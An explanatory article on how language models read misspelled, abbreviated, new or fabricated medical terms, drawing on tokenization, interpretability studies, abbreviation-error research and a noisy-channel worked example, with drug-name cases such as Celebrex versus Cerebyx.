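# How language models respond to unfamiliar or misspelled medical terms

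## Where unfamiliar medical terms come from and how a model can respond

People put medical questions to chatbots built on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Some of these questions contain an unfamiliar term, meaning a word that the model cannot reliably link to a meaning. It may be a drug name with two letters swapped, an abbreviation that only one hospital uses, the name of a medicine that reached the market last month, or a disease that somebody made up. The model can treat the term as a more familiar word, invent a meaning, guess from the word's parts, ask the user what they meant, or state that it does not recognize the term. The response matters because the user may take or skip a tablet based on it.

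### What a language model does with text

Software first splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model works with. A common word is usually one token. A rare drug name splits into several fragments, and a misspelling of a common drug name usually does too. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A paragraph of medical advice takes a hundred or more of these steps.

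Developers train the model in two broad stages. In the first, the model processes a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token. The model learns most of its pharmacology in this stage, but it learns a lot about a drug discussed on thousands of pages and hardly anything about one mentioned on only three. In the second stage, people compare answers or automatic graders score them, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that replies to questions, and it also affects how readily the assistant admits ignorance.

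A language model produces a next token for any string without looking words up, so it can continue a nonsense word as easily as "aspirin". A pharmacy database, by contrast, returns no match for a name it does not hold. Many assistants can now also search the web, which helps, but the model still writes the search query and can put the wrong name in it.

### Where the terms come from

Typing errors are the most obvious source of unfamiliar terms. People who type a long drug name from memory drop, double or swap letters. Handwriting also causes errors. Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman (2026) recall in *No BLT*, an article on acronyms in medical records, that doctors' illegible handwriting once led to wrong treatment and even deaths. Electronic records have nearly ended handwriting inside hospitals, but a patient can still misread a name when copying it from a scribbled note. When dictation software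 makes a mistake, it tends to output real words that sound like what the speaker said.

Software can transcribe an abbreviation correctly and still misinterpret it. Harshe and colleagues describe an AI scribe, a program that drafts the clinical note from the conversation in the consulting room, that expanded the "BBL" in "Sciton BBL" to "Brazilian Butt Lift". The speaker meant a broadband-light treatment for facial skin.

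Abbreviations are the best-documented source of unfamiliar terms, and many of them are local. *Diagnosis decoded*, a 2025 analysis of German hospital discharge summaries, found at least one abbreviation in 92% of the diagnosis sections. The rare ones were often specific to a single specialty, hospital or even physician. Harshe and colleagues asked doctors and nurses to send in unfamiliar acronyms from clinical notes, and the published list gives the meaning of two, AVCOOBTC and WOALS, as "unknown". An official list establishes an abbreviation's meaning only for the hospital that wrote it. AA means Alcoholics Anonymous on a Florida hospital's approved list and acute appendectomy on an Idaho hospital's.

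Other abbreviations are familiar but have too many meanings. Jin, Liu and Lu (2019), in *Deep Contextualized Biomedical Abbreviation Expansion*, collected 950 ambiguous abbreviations from research abstracts and found an average of 4.1 meanings for each. The commonest meaning covered about 64% of uses on average, so a reader who always chose it would be wrong roughly one time in three. (They had already removed abbreviations with a near-universal meaning, so this is a figure for the troublesome ones only.)

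Patients see medical shorthand more often than they used to, because American rules approved in 2020 require that they have access to their electronic records. The randomized trial *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension* (2022) tested ten common abbreviations on patients and found that comprehension rose from 62% to 95% when the researchers spelled them out. Fewer than 40% understood the abbreviations MI (myocardial infarction, a heart attack) or HTN (hypertension, high blood pressure). Pasting a line of medical notes into a chatbot is sensible, and patients who do it often have no idea what the writer meant.

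New drugs are unfamiliar because a model's training text stops at some date and doesn't include medicines that regulators approve afterwards. Foreign brand names are more likely to be unfamiliar when few web pages mention them. Doliprane, the French brand of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain), appears on so many pages that a large model's training text is unlikely to lack it, but a small manufacturer's brand from a small country may appear on almost none.

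The last group is terms that refer to nothing. A patient may misremember a name so badly that no one can identify the original, the term may come from an online hoax, or another chatbot may have invented it. Researchers also make up plausible medical terms to count how often a model explains something that does not exist.

### Six ways to respond

Suppose someone just home from hospital asks, "They gave me zoravastatin 20 mg, one at night. What is it for?" The name is made up for this example. It resembles atorvastatin and rosuvastatin, two widely used cholesterol-lowering drugs, and shares their ending.

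| Response | What the model does | One-sentence answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | Answers as if the user had written a familiar term, without mentioning the change | "Atorvastatin lowers your cholesterol, and you can take it at any time of day." |
| Stated correction | Answers about a different term and tells the user so | "I am reading this as atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, so please check the name on the box." |
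| Confabulated meaning | Invents a definition and presents it as fact | "Zoravastatin is a newer statin for people who get muscle pain on the older ones." |
| Labelled guess | Infers a meaning from word parts or context and marks it as a guess | "I don't know this name, but its ending suggests a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol." |
| Clarifying question | Asks before answering | "Does the box read atorvastatin, rosuvastatin or something else?" |
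| Abstention | Declines to give a meaning | "I don't recognise zoravastatin, so I can't tell you what it is for, but your pharmacist can." |

In four of the six answers, the patient is taking something for cholesterol, and if the box does read atorvastatin, the silent correction is accurate. But unlike the stated correction, it doesn't prompt the patient to check, and a wrong substitution would look the same to them.

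These responses can be hard to tell apart in practice. If the model had kept the user's spelling and written "zoravastatin lowers your cholesterol, and you can take it at any time of day", nobody could tell from the sentence alone whether it had used facts about atorvastatin without saying so, reasoned from the ending or made the whole thing up. A creative guess (a meaning inferred from parts or context) can be right and still mislead if the model presents it as knowledge. Good answers also combine responses, for example by offering a labelled guess and then asking about the box. The table leaves out the failure of skipping a term altogether. Harshe and colleagues point out that clinicians sometimes skip an acronym they do not understand and so miss information about the patient. A model that summarises a long record can drop the term in the same way.

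A model can also over-abstain by declining to explain a real term that it could have explained, which leaves the patient without the information they asked for.

### One string, three cases

Which answer is right depends on what lies behind the string, and there are three possibilities.

The patient may have misspelled a real term. If atorvastatin is the only plausible candidate, the model serves them best by saying that it assumes they mean atorvastatin and then answering, since they can easily check the name on the box. Here, though, rosuvastatin is also a close match, and both drugs come in 20 mg tablets, so the dose doesn't show which one the patient means. Because rosuvastatin is stronger per milligram, asking the patient which drug they mean is worth the delay.

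Zoravastatin may instead be a real drug that was approved after the model's training text ends. In that case, the patient's spelling is correct and any correction is an error, even a polite one, which the patient may accept out of deference. The model can properly decline to identify the drug, search a current source, or say that the ending suggests a statin and that this is a guess.

The remaining possibility is that no such drug exists. The question then contains a false presupposition, that there is a medicine by this name. Any explanation of the drug would be wrong, and even a careful guess would imply that it is real. The model can help by questioning the name and suggesting that the patient check the box or ask the pharmacist.

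The model receives the same tokens in all three cases. Closeness to a known name is some evidence of a misspelling, and a dose and a time of day suggest a real medicine, but neither is proof. Models have particular difficulty distinguishing a real drug that was absent from their training data from one that does not exist. This is a reason to prefer "I don't recognise this name", which is true in both cases, to "this drug does not exist", which could lead a patient to believe wrongly that their new medicine is a mistake.

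The distinction among these three cases also affects how to interpret experiments. A model can get a perfect score by refusing every unusual word if the test contains only fabricated terms, or by correcting every unusual word if it contains only misspellings. Neither policy would be safe with real patients, whose questions include all three cases.

### The same hazard among clinicians

Hospitals had problems with misread abbreviations long before they used chatbots. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation, collects reports of medication errors from practitioners and publishes the abbreviations that caused them in its *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (ISMP, 2024). Each entry gives the intended meaning, the mistaken one and a safer way to write it.

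Some entries concern the shape of the writing. A "U" for units can look like a zero, so that 4U of a drug is read as 40. Language models avoid most of these errors when the text is typed, unless it was transcribed from a scan or photograph. In other entries, the reader gets every letter right but identifies the wrong drug. AZT, meant as the HIV drug zidovudine, has been misread as azithromycin (an antibiotic) and azathioprine (which suppresses the immune system). HCT, meant as hydrocortisone, has been misread as the blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide. "IV vanc", for intravenous vancomycin, has been misread as Invanz, a different antibiotic, and NoAC, a "novel oral anticoagulant", as "no anticoagulant". A pharmacist who reads "IV vanc" as Invanz and dispenses it has made a silent correction.

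ISMP ends the list with a rule that readers who are unsure what an abbreviation means must ask the person who used it. A chatbot can ask a clarifying question, but it often cannot ask the writer, because the text may be a discharge letter that a patient has pasted in.

Whole drug names cause similar confusion. ISMP keeps a separate list of look-alike drug names that people mix up in writing or speech, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. One remedy is to print the distinctive letters in capitals, as in chlorproMAZINE. The capitals help people read a correct name, but they don't help when someone has written one drug's name instead of another. A model also has trouble detecting that mistake, because the wrong name is a familiar word, spelled correctly.

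The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert on abbreviations in 2001, set hospitals the goal of banning dangerous ones a year later, and drew up its own "Do Not Use" list in 2004, according to its *Facts About the “Do Not Use” List/Prohibited Abbreviations*. The list bars U and IU for units, QD and QOD for "every day" and "every other day", and MS, MSO4 and MgSO4, which lead staff to confuse morphine with magnesium sulfate. It also bars a trailing zero after the decimal point (1.0 mg can be misread as 10 mg) and a missing zero before it (.5 mg can be misread as 5 mg). The Joint Commission deleted the separate requirement to follow this list from its hospital standards effective January 1, 2026, but hospitals must still use standardised abbreviations. The label it gave the deletion covers both requirements replaced by a more direct rule and requirements moved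 into guidance.

Jayatilake and Oyibo (2023), in *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records*, asked 46 volunteer doctors and nurses at an English hospital to interpret 20 abbreviations from their own patients' records, with the option to write "do not know". On average they gave the intended meaning for 6.4 of the 20, or 32%, and none of them read AP as abdominal pain. Nurses averaged 23%, consultants 37.5% and doctors in training 41%.

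LBP stood for lower back pain, but 26 of the 46 volunteers wrote "lying blood pressure" and another 8 wrote "low blood pressure", so about three-quarters gave a wrong meaning. At least half of the volunteers also didn't know TATT (tired all the time), but none of them gave a wrong meaning for it. They left it blank or admitted that they did not know. This is probably because everyday ward work suggests another meaning for LBP but not for TATT.

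The 32% is not the error rate on hospital wards, because the sample was small, the organisers chose abbreviations that at least one of them had not known, and the volunteers saw no surrounding text. But readers also misinterpret abbreviations in context. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* (2025) cites an earlier study in which general practitioners in Sydney read the six most common abbreviations from a hospital's discharge letters in their original sentences, and up to 47% misinterpreted them.

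Harm is harder to count than misreading, but individual cases show how it happens. In *PLACID*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) retell a case in which a clinician read "CA" as cardiac arrest when it meant cancer. The patient underwent an unnecessary resuscitation, and their chemotherapy was delayed. Harshe and colleagues cite another case, in which someone read "CP" as cerebral palsy when it meant cleft palate, and the patient carried the wrong diagnosis for four years.

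## How a model settles on a reading of an unknown string

A language model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, so one wrong letter can change every token in a word. Before the model can answer, it has to combine the tokens into something that works like a word, and the rest of the question influences which word that is. Researchers have traced parts of this process by measuring and altering the numbers inside models, mostly small ones that anyone can download. Their test words are nearly all everyday English or the names of people, films and places, so applying the results to drug names takes some extrapolation.

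### A misspelling changes the tokens

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 (2023), which splits text into tokens, keeps "development" as a single token. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) shows how typos split the word. Without the "p", it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". With two letters swapped, it becomes four tokens. With an extra "f", it becomes "dev", the unrelated word "elf", "op" and "ment".

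A correctly spelled word can also split into fragments unrelated to its meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the same tokenizer cuts into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", losing both "north" and "east". "Hawaii" takes two tokens with its capital letter and four without, so a patient who types a brand name in lower case may give the model different fragments from those in its training text. Correctly spelled drug names often split too, so an odd sequence of fragments is poor evidence of a misspelling.

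### Early layers rebuild the word

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and revises it in a series of layers. Llama 2 7B, the model that Kaplan and colleagues mainly studied, has 32 layers and 7 billion adjustable numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's list separately.

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that the model assembles the whole word at its last fragment. To test this, they artificially split words that are normally single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked whether the numbers at the last fragment were closer to the original word's entry in the model's vocabulary than to any other entry. They repeated the test with misspelled words. Words that always take several tokens have no single entry to compare with, so for those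 they copied the numbers into a new prompt and checked whether the model could repeat the word.

| Input to Llama 2 7B | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word, split artificially | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelled word | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that always takes several tokens | 64% | 77.4% |

About a third of the misspelled words did not match the original in any layer. The model may still have understood some of them, since it might represent a word adequately without matching its vocabulary entry. The newer Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B recovered more words, and today's largest models may well recover even more.

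Kaplan and colleagues call the store of words that a model can rebuild its "inner lexicon". They also showed that recalling facts depends on this rebuilding. When they split country names into fragments and asked for the capital, Llama 2 7B answered 88% correctly. When they cancelled the few feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, about 5% of the total, accuracy fell to 41%. Cancelling the same number of updates at random reduced it only to 74%. A model may have plenty of information about a drug and still fail to use it because the fragments did not combine into the drug's name.

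Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined the same process in twelve models from eight families. Attention first passes a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, and a feed-forward step then combines that signal with the last fragment. This happens over roughly the first one to ten layers, depending on how the model encodes word order. The result depends heavily on where the word is split. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted sensible next words such as "technology". But when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

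Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving a word from a store. Busigin and Pinter turned the step's output up and down and found that the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly, with no threshold, which they take as evidence against a look-up. If they are right, an unfamiliar string still produces a list of numbers at this stage, probably one that resembles the lists for similar words, rather than a "no match". But their method only works on words that have a single-token form, and they say it cannot test rare words and technical terms, which include most drug names.

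The numbers a model computes for a nonsense word differ from those for a real one. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 real words, made nonwords by shuffling their fragments, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the numbers at the last fragment. The classifier was right 89% of the time at the best layer. It tended to misclassify rare real words, such as "Unitarianism", as nonwords and to label nonwords that resembled real ones, such as "quadruropic", as real. This pattern is awkward for medicine because a little-known foreign brand is a rare real word, and a fabricated term like zoravastatin consists of parts that real drug names also contain.

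### The rest of the question favours some readings

Language models use context to read misspelled words, much as a person does with "the vet examined the hrose". In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that do this. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". They kept the questions that each model answered correctly, then inserted stray characters into the most informative words, as in "a youneg s5wan". With one typo, the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) still answered 86% of these questions correctly, and the largest (27 billion) answered 95%.

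The researchers then searched for "typo neurons", individual values in the feed-forward steps that are larger for misspelled text than for clean text. To rule out an effect of the extra tokens alone, they also compared the misspelled text with clean text split into the same number of tokens. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos lowered the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while accuracy was 87% with the same number of random neurons switched off. In the largest Gemma model, switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy only from 95% to 91%.

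All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, where, according to earlier research, a model draws on the wider sentence. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these layers are central to correcting typos from context. The evidence is only suggestive, because their method cannot separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs. The evidence for specialised attention units is weaker, because in the two larger Gemma models, switching off the units they identified as responding to typos did less damage than switching off random ones.

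Switching off the typo neurons also reduced the smallest model's accuracy on definitions without typos, from 100% to 84%. So the model seems to handle misspellings with the same machinery as ordinary text. These models show no sign of a separate correction step like the one in a phone's autocorrect, which the phone can display and the user can undo. This helps to explain how a model can correct a word without mentioning it.

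### The noisy-channel account

The combined effect of spelling and context is easier to see with a formula that spelling correctors used long before large language models existed. The formula assumes that the writer had a word in mind and that a "noisy channel", such as hurried typing or a bad memory, turned it into the string on the screen:

P(word | string, context) ∝ P(string | word) × P(word | context)

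P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right is the chance that someone who meant the word would produce this string. The second is the chance that someone would mean the word in this context. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two factors for each candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products to make the shares add up to 100%.

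The formula describes how a model tends to behave. Developers do not program it into models, and a model need not calculate the two factors separately.

Suppose a patient asks about "Cerebrex". The string is one edit away from Celebrex, a painkiller often used for arthritis (change the first "r" to an "l"), and two edits away from Cerebyx, a seizure drug (delete the second "r" and change the "e" after it to a "y"). All the probabilities here are invented. Suppose the chance of typing "Cerebrex" is 0.01 for someone who means Celebrex and 0.001 for someone who means Cerebyx. Suppose also that, if the question is about seizures, the chance that the patient means Celebrex is 0.02 and the chance that they mean Cerebyx is 0.3.

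- Celebrex: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002
- Cerebyx: 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

Cerebyx is the more likely reading, although its spelling differs more from what the patient typed. But the patient may also have typed the name correctly, in which case Cerebrex is an unfamiliar term, either because the drug is new or because it does not exist. If that possibility is given a weight of 0.0001, the total is 0.0006, and the shares are 33% for Celebrex, 50% for Cerebyx and 17% for an unfamiliar term.

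If the same patient uses the same string to ask about joint pain, we can swap the two context probabilities, so that Celebrex has 0.3 and Cerebyx 0.02. The products become 0.003 for Celebrex and 0.00002 for Cerebyx, and Celebrex accounts for 96% of the total.

The unknown term seems minor in both cases, but it becomes the main factor when the context fits neither drug. For example, in a question about tablets to prevent malaria, each drug might have a context probability of only 0.0001.

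| Subject of the question | Celebrex | Cerebyx | Unknown term | Leading reading if one ignores unknown terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 33% | 50% | 17% | Cerebyx, 60% |
| Joint pain | 96% | 0.6% | 3% | Celebrex, 99% |
| Malaria tablets | 1% | 0.1% | 99% | Celebrex, 91% |

In the malaria case, both known drugs are very poor candidates. A calculation limited to those two must still divide 100% between them, and it gives 91% to the slightly better one. That figure is high only because the calculation leaves out the right answer. A system that always picks the best match among the terms it knows will make this error with every new drug and every fabricated term.

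Even if a patient has seizures, mentioning a capsule makes Cerebyx very unlikely, because it comes only as an injection. The remaining probability is split between Celebrex and an unknown term.

The formula also quantifies how hard it is to detect a wrong name that is itself a real drug. Suppose someone with seizures means Cerebyx but types "Celebrex." Let the chance of typing "Celebrex" be 0.95 for a person who means it and 0.0005 for a person who means Cerebyx. With the same context probabilities as before, the products are 0.019 for Celebrex and 0.00015 for Cerebyx, so Celebrex gets 99% of the probability. The context would have to favor Cerebyx far more strongly to overcome an exact match.

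### One reading goes into the answer

When the model begins its reply to the seizure question, it assigns some probability to opening words that lead to Cerebyx, some to words that lead to Celebrex, and some to "I don't recognise". The patient never sees these probabilities. If the reply begins "Cerebyx is", the rest follows as fluently as if the patient had typed Cerebyx. A second attempt might produce an equally fluent paragraph about Celebrex. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the alternatives can appear there, but the final answer can still leave them out.

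An experiment on a related problem suggests that models usually don't mention when they have guessed what a question is about. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that leave out their subject, so a model has to assume one to answer. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and only 27 of them (5.7%) stated the assumption or pointed out the missing context before answering. Of the attempted answers, 52% were wrong. Only 27.3% of these wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, and that difference could easily be chance. A misspelled drug name isn't the same as a missing subject, but in both cases the model has to choose what the question refers to and can answer without mentioning the choice.

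### Signals that a name is familiar

To weigh an unknown term properly, a model needs some internal sign that it has little information about the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and similar results in Llama 3.1 8B.

In one study, researchers asked language models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown names, whether the name belonged to a player or a song. These general features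 were clearest in the middle layers.

In one of their examples, the feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", and the feature for unknown names is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". This is encouraging because it means the model can have a signal that a name is wrong even when it is one letter away from a very famous one. It is a single example, though, and it contrasts with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 often rebuilds the intended word from a typo. Both findings can be true, since a model may process one misspelling as unfamiliar and another as the real word. The unknown-name feature also doesn't separate real names from invented ones. It was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but the unknown-name features were also more active on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, so the feature would probably respond similarly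 to a new drug and a fabricated one.

The features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they increased the unknown-name feature, it declined to answer nearly all of them. When they increased the known-name feature instead, it declined slightly less often, and it invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which makes it harder for them to extract facts.

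A model's answers do not necessarily reflect this signal. When researchers asked the smaller Gemma model "Are you sure you know" the player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Asking a chatbot whether it has heard of a drug is therefore a weak check. Software that reads the internal features directly might give a more reliable warning.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When a user asks a question, a group of features that lead to "I can't answer" is active by default, and features for known names suppress it. The model can say which sport Michael Jordan plays because his name activates the known-name features. But when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, it declines because nothing suppresses the "I can't answer" features. When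 the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the facts are missing. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It had enough information about Karpathy to activate the known-name features weakly, but no reliable information about his papers. The weak activation still suppressed the default of declining to answer, and once the model started to answer, it produced a plausible title. When the researchers turned the known-name features down far enough, the model declined.

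Partly familiar names are common in medicine. A model may have seen a new drug's name in a few clinical trial announcements that did not mention its dose. A made-up name may share an ending with twenty real drugs. Either name might suppress the model's default of declining to answer, as the name Karpathy did in the experiment, and let the model produce a dose. The analogy is tentative because the experiment traced people's names in one model, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

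### Why guessing pays

Training determines how easily a model gives a confident answer about a string that is only weakly familiar. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both pretraining and post-training push models towards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues make a statistical argument about the first stage. They consider how well the model's own probabilities can sort a set of statements, half valid and half invalid, into those two groups. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of mistakes in this sorting task. Two correction terms lower this limit, but both are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once,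 the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage. The link between a brand name and its active ingredient is often nearly as arbitrary, so rarely mentioned brands should lead to similar errors.

The second stage could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In an invented test of 100 medical terms, two models each explain 60 correctly. For the other 40, Model A answers "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 10 right. Model B therefore scores 70 and Model A scores 60.

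- Model A: 60 + 40 × 0 = 60 points
- Model B: 60 + 40 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0) = 70 points

Model B scores higher, even though it gives 30 false explanations and Model A gives none. A developer who selects models by this score will select the one that guesses. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." If the scoring deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer, the two models would tie at 60, and any larger penalty would put Model A ahead.

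Telling a model to answer only when it is sure may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of scoring and describes a second pressure toward confident answers. When people compare answers during training, they often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. The model trained to predict their ratings reproduces this preference, which then shapes the chatbot's answers. Changing how public tests are scored would not remove that preference.

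Published evidence that developers train for more than scores on public tests counts against a strong version of the incentive argument. Anthropic had reported five months earlier that training Claude not to invent answers was relatively successful, though imperfect, and that the model often declined to answer when it lacked the facts. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's developers included examples of declining in Gemma 2's training, which the developers reported had improved its factual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues accept that later training can reduce invention, but argue that a few specialised tests cannot outweigh the many that penalise admitting ignorance. Their argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

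Better scoring also has a practical limit. Model A in the example always declines at the right moment, but a real model can do that only if something inside it separates what it can answer from what it can't. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found that their best uncertainty feature ranked a correct and a wrong answer in the right order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model with a signal that weak would still, however the test was scored, explain some terms it should have declined and decline some it could have explained.

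## Silent correction of misspelled terms

Someone who asks a chatbot about "diabtes" wants an answer about diabetes and probably doesn't want a remark on their spelling, so silent correction does no harm. It becomes dangerous when the user types the name of one drug or disease and the model answers about another. Researchers have measured fairly well how often models still answer correctly after a typo, but have hardly measured how often models swap one medical term for another without telling the user.

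### Why correction usually helps

Typos are too common for a model to ask about each one. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 14% of health searches contain a typo. If people write to chatbots as they write to search engines, a model that asked about every typo would interrupt about one question in seven, often over an ordinary word such as "becuase".

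Misspelled drug names usually have one plausible target too. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs*, an analysis of medical records in Portuguese, traced 1,442 misspelled forms to 409 drugs. The matching program compared only spelling and sound, yet every form it assigned to the diabetes drug glibenclamide was a real misspelling of that name, as were 84% of the forms it assigned to the allergy drug loratadine. A language model can also use the rest of the question, so it should do better.

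Software that can't interpret misspellings is of little use with real input. In *MixRx* (2026), a look-up table of drug interactions was right about every known combination when the names were spelled correctly. With misspelled names, it found no exact matches, and accepting partial matches raised its accuracy only to 20%. Failing to resolve a name can also harm a patient. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* points out that hospital staff may withhold a necessary treatment while they work out which drug a misspelled order means.

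ChatGPT could already interpret misspelled medical terms fairly well in 2023. In September of that year, Yan, Liu and colleagues asked it 263 questions in Chinese about inflammatory bowel disease for *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (2025). It ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and they were surprised by how well it coped with spelling errors. It even understood an outdated Chinese name for the drug infliximab, in which two of the six characters differ from the current name but sound almost the same.

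Misspellings affected earlier models much more. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) tested how well ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on hospital notes, could judge whether one sentence about a patient follows from another. Its accuracy was 82.4% on clean text and 76.8% after they deleted one letter from one word. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews later work and reports that GPT-4 handled misspellings almost as well as human readers. But the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that all the large models in the studies it covered still lost some performance on misspelled text.

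### Where correction goes wrong

Some misspellings could refer to either of two drugs. *An unsupervised and customizable misspelling generator for mining noisy health-related text sources* (2018) describes a program that lists likely misspellings of a drug name so that researchers can search for them. Its list for the sedative diazepam includes "oxazepam", which is the correct name of a different sedative with different doses.

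The list for Klonopin, a brand of the seizure and panic drug clonazepam, includes "klonodine". That string is two edits from Klonopin, with the "p" changed to a "d" and an "e" added. It is also two edits from clonidine, a blood-pressure drug, with the "c" changed to a "k" and the first "i" changed to an "o". As with Cerebrex, the choice between the two drugs depends on context.

Context can also fail to show which drug a patient means. If a patient asks, "Can I stop taking klonodine suddenly?", the question fits both clonidine and Klonopin, because stopping either one abruptly is dangerous. A model that silently corrects the word to clonidine will rightly advise against stopping suddenly and warn about a surge in blood pressure, but a patient who takes Klonopin needs a warning about seizures.

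A misspelling can also resemble two names for the same ingredient. The program lists "oxycoton" under oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, but the misspelling is equally close to OxyContin, a brand of slow-release oxycodone tablets. A patient usually takes OxyContin every 12 hours and ordinary oxycodone tablets every four to six. A model could therefore identify the ingredient correctly and still give the wrong dosing interval.

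Short names are riskier because a single wrong letter changes more of the word. *Automatic Identification of Individual Drugs in Death Certificates* describes a search program that also looks for one-letter errors such as "fuoxetine" for fluoxetine. Its developers left out names of fewer than five letters, such as Tums and urea, because their one-letter variants would have been too ambiguous.

A model may silently change a rare term to a common one that differs by one letter, even when the user spells it correctly. Aphasia, the loss of language, is a familiar consequence of a stroke. A stroke can also cause aphagia, the inability to swallow, but this word is much rarer. If a daughter asks how to give tablets to her father, who has had aphagia since his stroke, a model that mistakes the word for "aphasia" may suggest short sentences and picture cards instead of warning her that he could choke.

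Folinic acid and folic acid differ by two letters. Doctors give folinic acid to protect patients from high doses of the cancer drug methotrexate. Folic acid, the common vitamin, can't protect them because methotrexate blocks the enzyme the body needs to activate it.

A model that represents both words well should leave a correct spelling alone. The risk of a wrong correction is greatest when the model represents the rarer word only weakly, which Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest can happen.

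A model can also wrongly "correct" a properly spelled name that was not in its training data. American regulators approved the painkiller suzetrigine in January 2025, so an older model's training data may not include the name. The best-known drug with the same ending is lamotrigine, which treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. If the model substituted lamotrigine, it might give someone recovering from surgery that drug's dosing schedule, in which the dose rises slowly over several weeks.

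A silent correction can also affect the rest of the conversation. Once the model has written "clonidine", its answers to follow-up questions about side effects or alcohol are likely to be about clonidine too.

### What accuracy tests show about typos

Joshi tested a GPT model, a Llama model (the main text gives no version for either) and BlueBERT, an older model that sorts text into categories. All three judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. GPT and Llama also answered a question about a medical note. The researchers scored the models on the original texts and on damaged copies. They added typos, replaced words with homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel") or removed words, each at three levels of severity.

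The table shows the effect on the models' scores, with 24 comparisons for each type of damage.

| Damage | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

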